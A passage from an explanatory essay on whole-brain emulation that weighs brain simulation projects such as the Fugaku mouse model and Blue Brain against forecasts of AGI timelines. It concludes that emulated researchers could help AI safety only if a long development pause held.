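According to SciTechDaily, the digital brain behaves like a real one, but the article mentions no comparison with recordings from living mice, no test of behaviour and no experimentally confirmed prediction. The researchers were more careful. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, also an author of the 2025 survey, called the simulation a technical milestone, and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications called it "only the first step".

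An earlier Allen Institute model shows why such comparisons matter. It covered about 230,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex, and in 2020 its builders reported that it reproduced several features of recorded activity, such as average firing rates and preferences for the direction of movement. A 2023 study found that it didn't reproduce another feature, the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex. The researchers improved the fit by changing connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas. A model that reproduces some features of brain activity can therefore fail to reproduce others, and the Fugaku model has over forty times as many neurons to simulate accurately.

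The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland is the best-known brain simulation project to fall short of its aims. In 2009 its founder, Henry Markram, said a detailed artificial human brain was possible within ten years. The project's most significant recent model, published in 2024, covers part of a young rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons.

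Within that smaller scope, the project's model produced spontaneous activity like that of living animals and responded to simulated whisker movements with realistic timing. It also reproduced the results of some experiments in which researchers had switched off particular neurons with light. The project's methods for combining scattered data influenced later models of the mouse brain.

But Blue Brain had no connectome to work from. It placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual volume, connected cells whose branches came close together, and then removed synapses until their density matched measurements. Later data from mouse visual cortex showed that proximity alone doesn't determine which neurons connect. The team also filled gaps with data from mice and adult rats, and tested the model with whisker signals even though it represents a part of the cortex that doesn't specialise in whiskers.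 The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the wiring was only statistically realistic. Statistical realism might be enough for studying how cortex works in general, but it couldn't preserve a particular person's values.

### When emulation might arrive

Estimates of when animals will be emulated vary widely, even among people who work together. Eon Systems, the company behind the "uploaded" fly, hopes to emulate a mouse by early 2028. In May 2026, the Allen Institute reported in an article on the 2025 survey that scientists expect full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades.

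| Source | Fly or zebrafish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eon Systems, March 2026 | Claims a fly already | By early 2028 | Eventually |
| Allen Institute, May 2026 | 2029–2034 | No date | A few decades |
| Schons, for Asimov Press | Within years | No date for an emulation | Likely in the next few decades |

Eon's date for a mouse is earlier than the Allen Institute's earliest date for a fly, although a mouse has 500 times as many neurons. Part of the gap must come from their different definitions of emulation. Eon also has a commercial interest in optimism, and Philip Shiu, who helped write the 2025 survey, holds shares in the company. The later estimates are more believable because nobody has finished mapping a mouse brain, and models of far smaller brains still fail some basic tests.

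Forecasts for AI are at least as uncertain, but most of the plausible range comes before human emulation or overlaps with it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and are based on a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If "a few decades" means 20 to 30 years, human emulation would arrive between 2046 and 2056, at about the same time. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

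The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects faster change. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If that continued for three years, the Allen Institute's shortest estimate for emulating a fly, the tasks would become about 250 to 500 times longer. The trend may not last, but at anything close to this rate, AI systems would be doing long research projects before anyone could emulate a mouse.

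Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks from AI. He writes in his Asimov Press essay that he is now less certain emulation would help, given how fast AI is developing, and that he puts more weight on emulation's value for medicine and basic science.

### What would have to be true for it to arrive in time

Advanced AI could shorten the wait by proofreading the maps, fitting the models and designing the experiments, but it could do less to speed up the physical work. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would take 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel. Finishing in one year would take about 300,000. Light microscopes might greatly reduce that number, but someone would still have to build them, prepare the tissue and test the whole process on animals first. Checking that an emulated mouse or monkey remained stable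 for a year would take a year, unless the emulation ran faster than real time.

Emulation could therefore help manage the arrival of powerful AI only if AI progress slowed a great deal or developers agreed to wait and kept to that agreement. An international pause with a 5% chance of collapsing each month would have a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of lasting one year, but less than a 5% chance of lasting five.

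Several other things would have to go well during that time. Fairly simple models of neurons would have to be enough, because computers would be too slow to run more detailed ones. Researchers would need to learn how synapses change over months and years, which few current models include. Funding would have to grow enormously, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The first emulations would also have to be trustworthy enough to use, although nobody would have much experience judging them.

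A pause long enough for all this would also give biological researchers many more years to work on AI safety, with help from the AI systems that already existed. Each of these researchers would cost far less than $150 million. The best case for emulated researchers is therefore limited to tasks that require human values and judgement, that AI can't safely do, and that living people couldn't finish in the same time.
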